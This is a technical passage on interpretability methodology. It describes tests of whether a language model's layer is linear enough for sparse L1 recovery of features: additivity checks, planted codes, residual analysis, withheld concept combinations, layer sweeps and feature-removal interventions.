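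### Adding two inputs

Linearity varies by model and layer, so researchers have to test the layer they plan to use. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim of linearity is well defined only once researchers specify the model, the location in it, the definition of a feature and the dataset. It makes sense to write these down before testing, since a layer might pass on common topics in news stories and fail on computer code.

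The most direct test is whether effects add up, which Klindt and colleagues checked with pictures. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes three properties that people call linearity: a linear classifier can separate a concept's values, changing a concept always moves $h$ in the same direction, and the vectors for separate concepts add up to the vector for their combination. L1 recovery needs the third property, but probes test only the first.

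For text, one can write four versions of a prompt, with neither concept, only the first, only the second, and both. If the layer is linear, the following interaction is zero:

$$\Delta = h_{\text{both}} - h_{\text{first}} - h_{\text{second}} + h_{\text{neither}}.$$

Paraphrasing each version shows how much $\Delta$ varies for unrelated reasons. The layer fails the test if $\Delta$ is clearly larger than this variation and about as long as the contribution of the weakest feature we want to recover. It also fails if the inner product of $\Delta$ with an absent feature's column is greater than $\lambda$, because the Lasso's optimality conditions imply that it would then tend to include that feature.

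Cosine similarity is too lenient for this test because it can be high even when the error is large. For example, suppose a random ReLU layer without biases receives two equally strong inputs at right angles. The sum of their separate activation vectors has a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the activation vector for both inputs together, but the difference between these two vectors is 43% as long as the vector for both inputs together. If typical inputs have 20 active concepts, the test should add the concepts being tested to prompts that already contain many others.

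### Planting known codes

To make the earlier test of a dictionary on artificial sparse inputs more realistic, we can treat the codes $\hat x$ that the solver found on real data as the true inputs. We then compute $A\hat x + b$, add the residual from a different input as noise, and solve again. If the solver doesn't recover these codes even though the layer is linear by construction, its results on real activations aren't trustworthy either.

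In a smaller version of the test, we add $\alpha a_j$ to a real activation vector $h$, for some feature $j$ that is absent from it, and run the solver again. The $j$-th coefficient should rise by about $\alpha$, less the usual shrinkage, and the others should hardly change. If several others do change, the solver is spreading one feature over several columns.

Planted data also provide a baseline for the error split of Engels and colleagues. Running the same autoencoder and regression on artificial activations from a linear layer shows how much "nonlinear error" the method itself creates, and only error beyond that amount is evidence about the real layer.

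### Looking for structure in the residual

If the remainder behaves like noise, nothing should predict the residual $h - (A\hat x + b)$ on new data. The first test is a linear regression of the residual on $h$. If it predicts the residual, the dictionary probably lacks some columns, or the penalty has shrunk the coefficients. Engels and colleagues checked for shrinkage by measuring the cosine similarity between the predicted error and $h$. Pure shrinkage would give a value near 1, but they found about 0.5.

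The next step is to add the products $\hat x_i\hat x_j$ as predictors for pairs of features that are often active together. In a linear layer with the right dictionary, these products should not improve the prediction. If they do, the layer has interactions that the dictionary leaves out. Another test is to enlarge the dictionary and check whether the unexplained variance keeps falling. If it levels off above zero, as in Gemma-2-9B, the linear assumption may be failing, but this test doesn't identify the cause.

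A small residual proves little, because the wrong features can reconstruct $h$ perfectly, as in the earlier ReLU example.

### Withholding combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues withheld combinations of artificial concepts. One can do the same with real data by removing every example in which two chosen concepts occur together, learning the dictionary from the rest, and testing recovery on the removed examples. The training data should still contain each of the two concepts separately, alongside a variety of other concepts. A clear drop in accuracy on the new combination, compared with familiar combinations of the same size, is a sign of failure.

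If recovery is equally poor on familiar and new combinations, the dictionary is the likely cause. If recovery is worse on new combinations but a per-sample solver removes the gap, the encoder is the likely cause. If the per-sample solver also fails only on new combinations, the layer may contain an interaction that was not apparent in the training data.

There are far too many combinations to test, so the overlap measure of Lu and colleagues is a sensible way to choose which to test first.

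### Sweeping over layers

The token probes show that the same model can look linear in its early layers and much less so in its middle layers, so testing a single layer can be misleading. Repeating the tests at every layer shows where L1 recovery might work. A jump in the interaction $\Delta$ from one layer to the next, relative to the length of the concepts' separate effects, suggests that the layer in between combines the concepts nonlinearly.

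The basis of the residual stream changes between layers, so each layer needs its own dictionary. A layer fails the linearity test if recovery is still poor with that dictionary, even though the same method correctly recovers planted codes of the same sparsity.

The best score among 26 layers will be partly due to luck. Lu and colleagues chose their layer on a separate 10% of the data, so their reported result doesn't include this luck.

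### Intervening on a recovered feature

The final check is to remove a feature by subtracting $\hat x_i a_i$ from $h$, run the remaining layers, and compare the output with a prediction made beforehand. If the feature represents "French", removing it should make French words less likely without changing the topic. Halving its strength should have a smaller effect in the same direction.

If the change has no effect, the model doesn't use the direction, at least for this input. A broad effect on unrelated outputs suggests that the column mixes several concepts. The change also has to have a larger effect than an arbitrary change of the same length. Engels and colleagues recount that replacing activations with autoencoder reconstructions seemed to harm a model unusually badly compared with random changes. The gap disappeared when researchers instead used the difference between two real activation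 vectors as the comparison, so such differences make a fairer control.

The control prompts should share wording with the target prompt. Rizwan and colleagues edited facts stored in a language model's weights, then asked it about other facts. The edit changed the model's top answer on 57% of prompts worded like the edited one and 49% of prompts worded differently. Testing only differently worded prompts would therefore underestimate the side effects, and the same may well be true for changes to activations.
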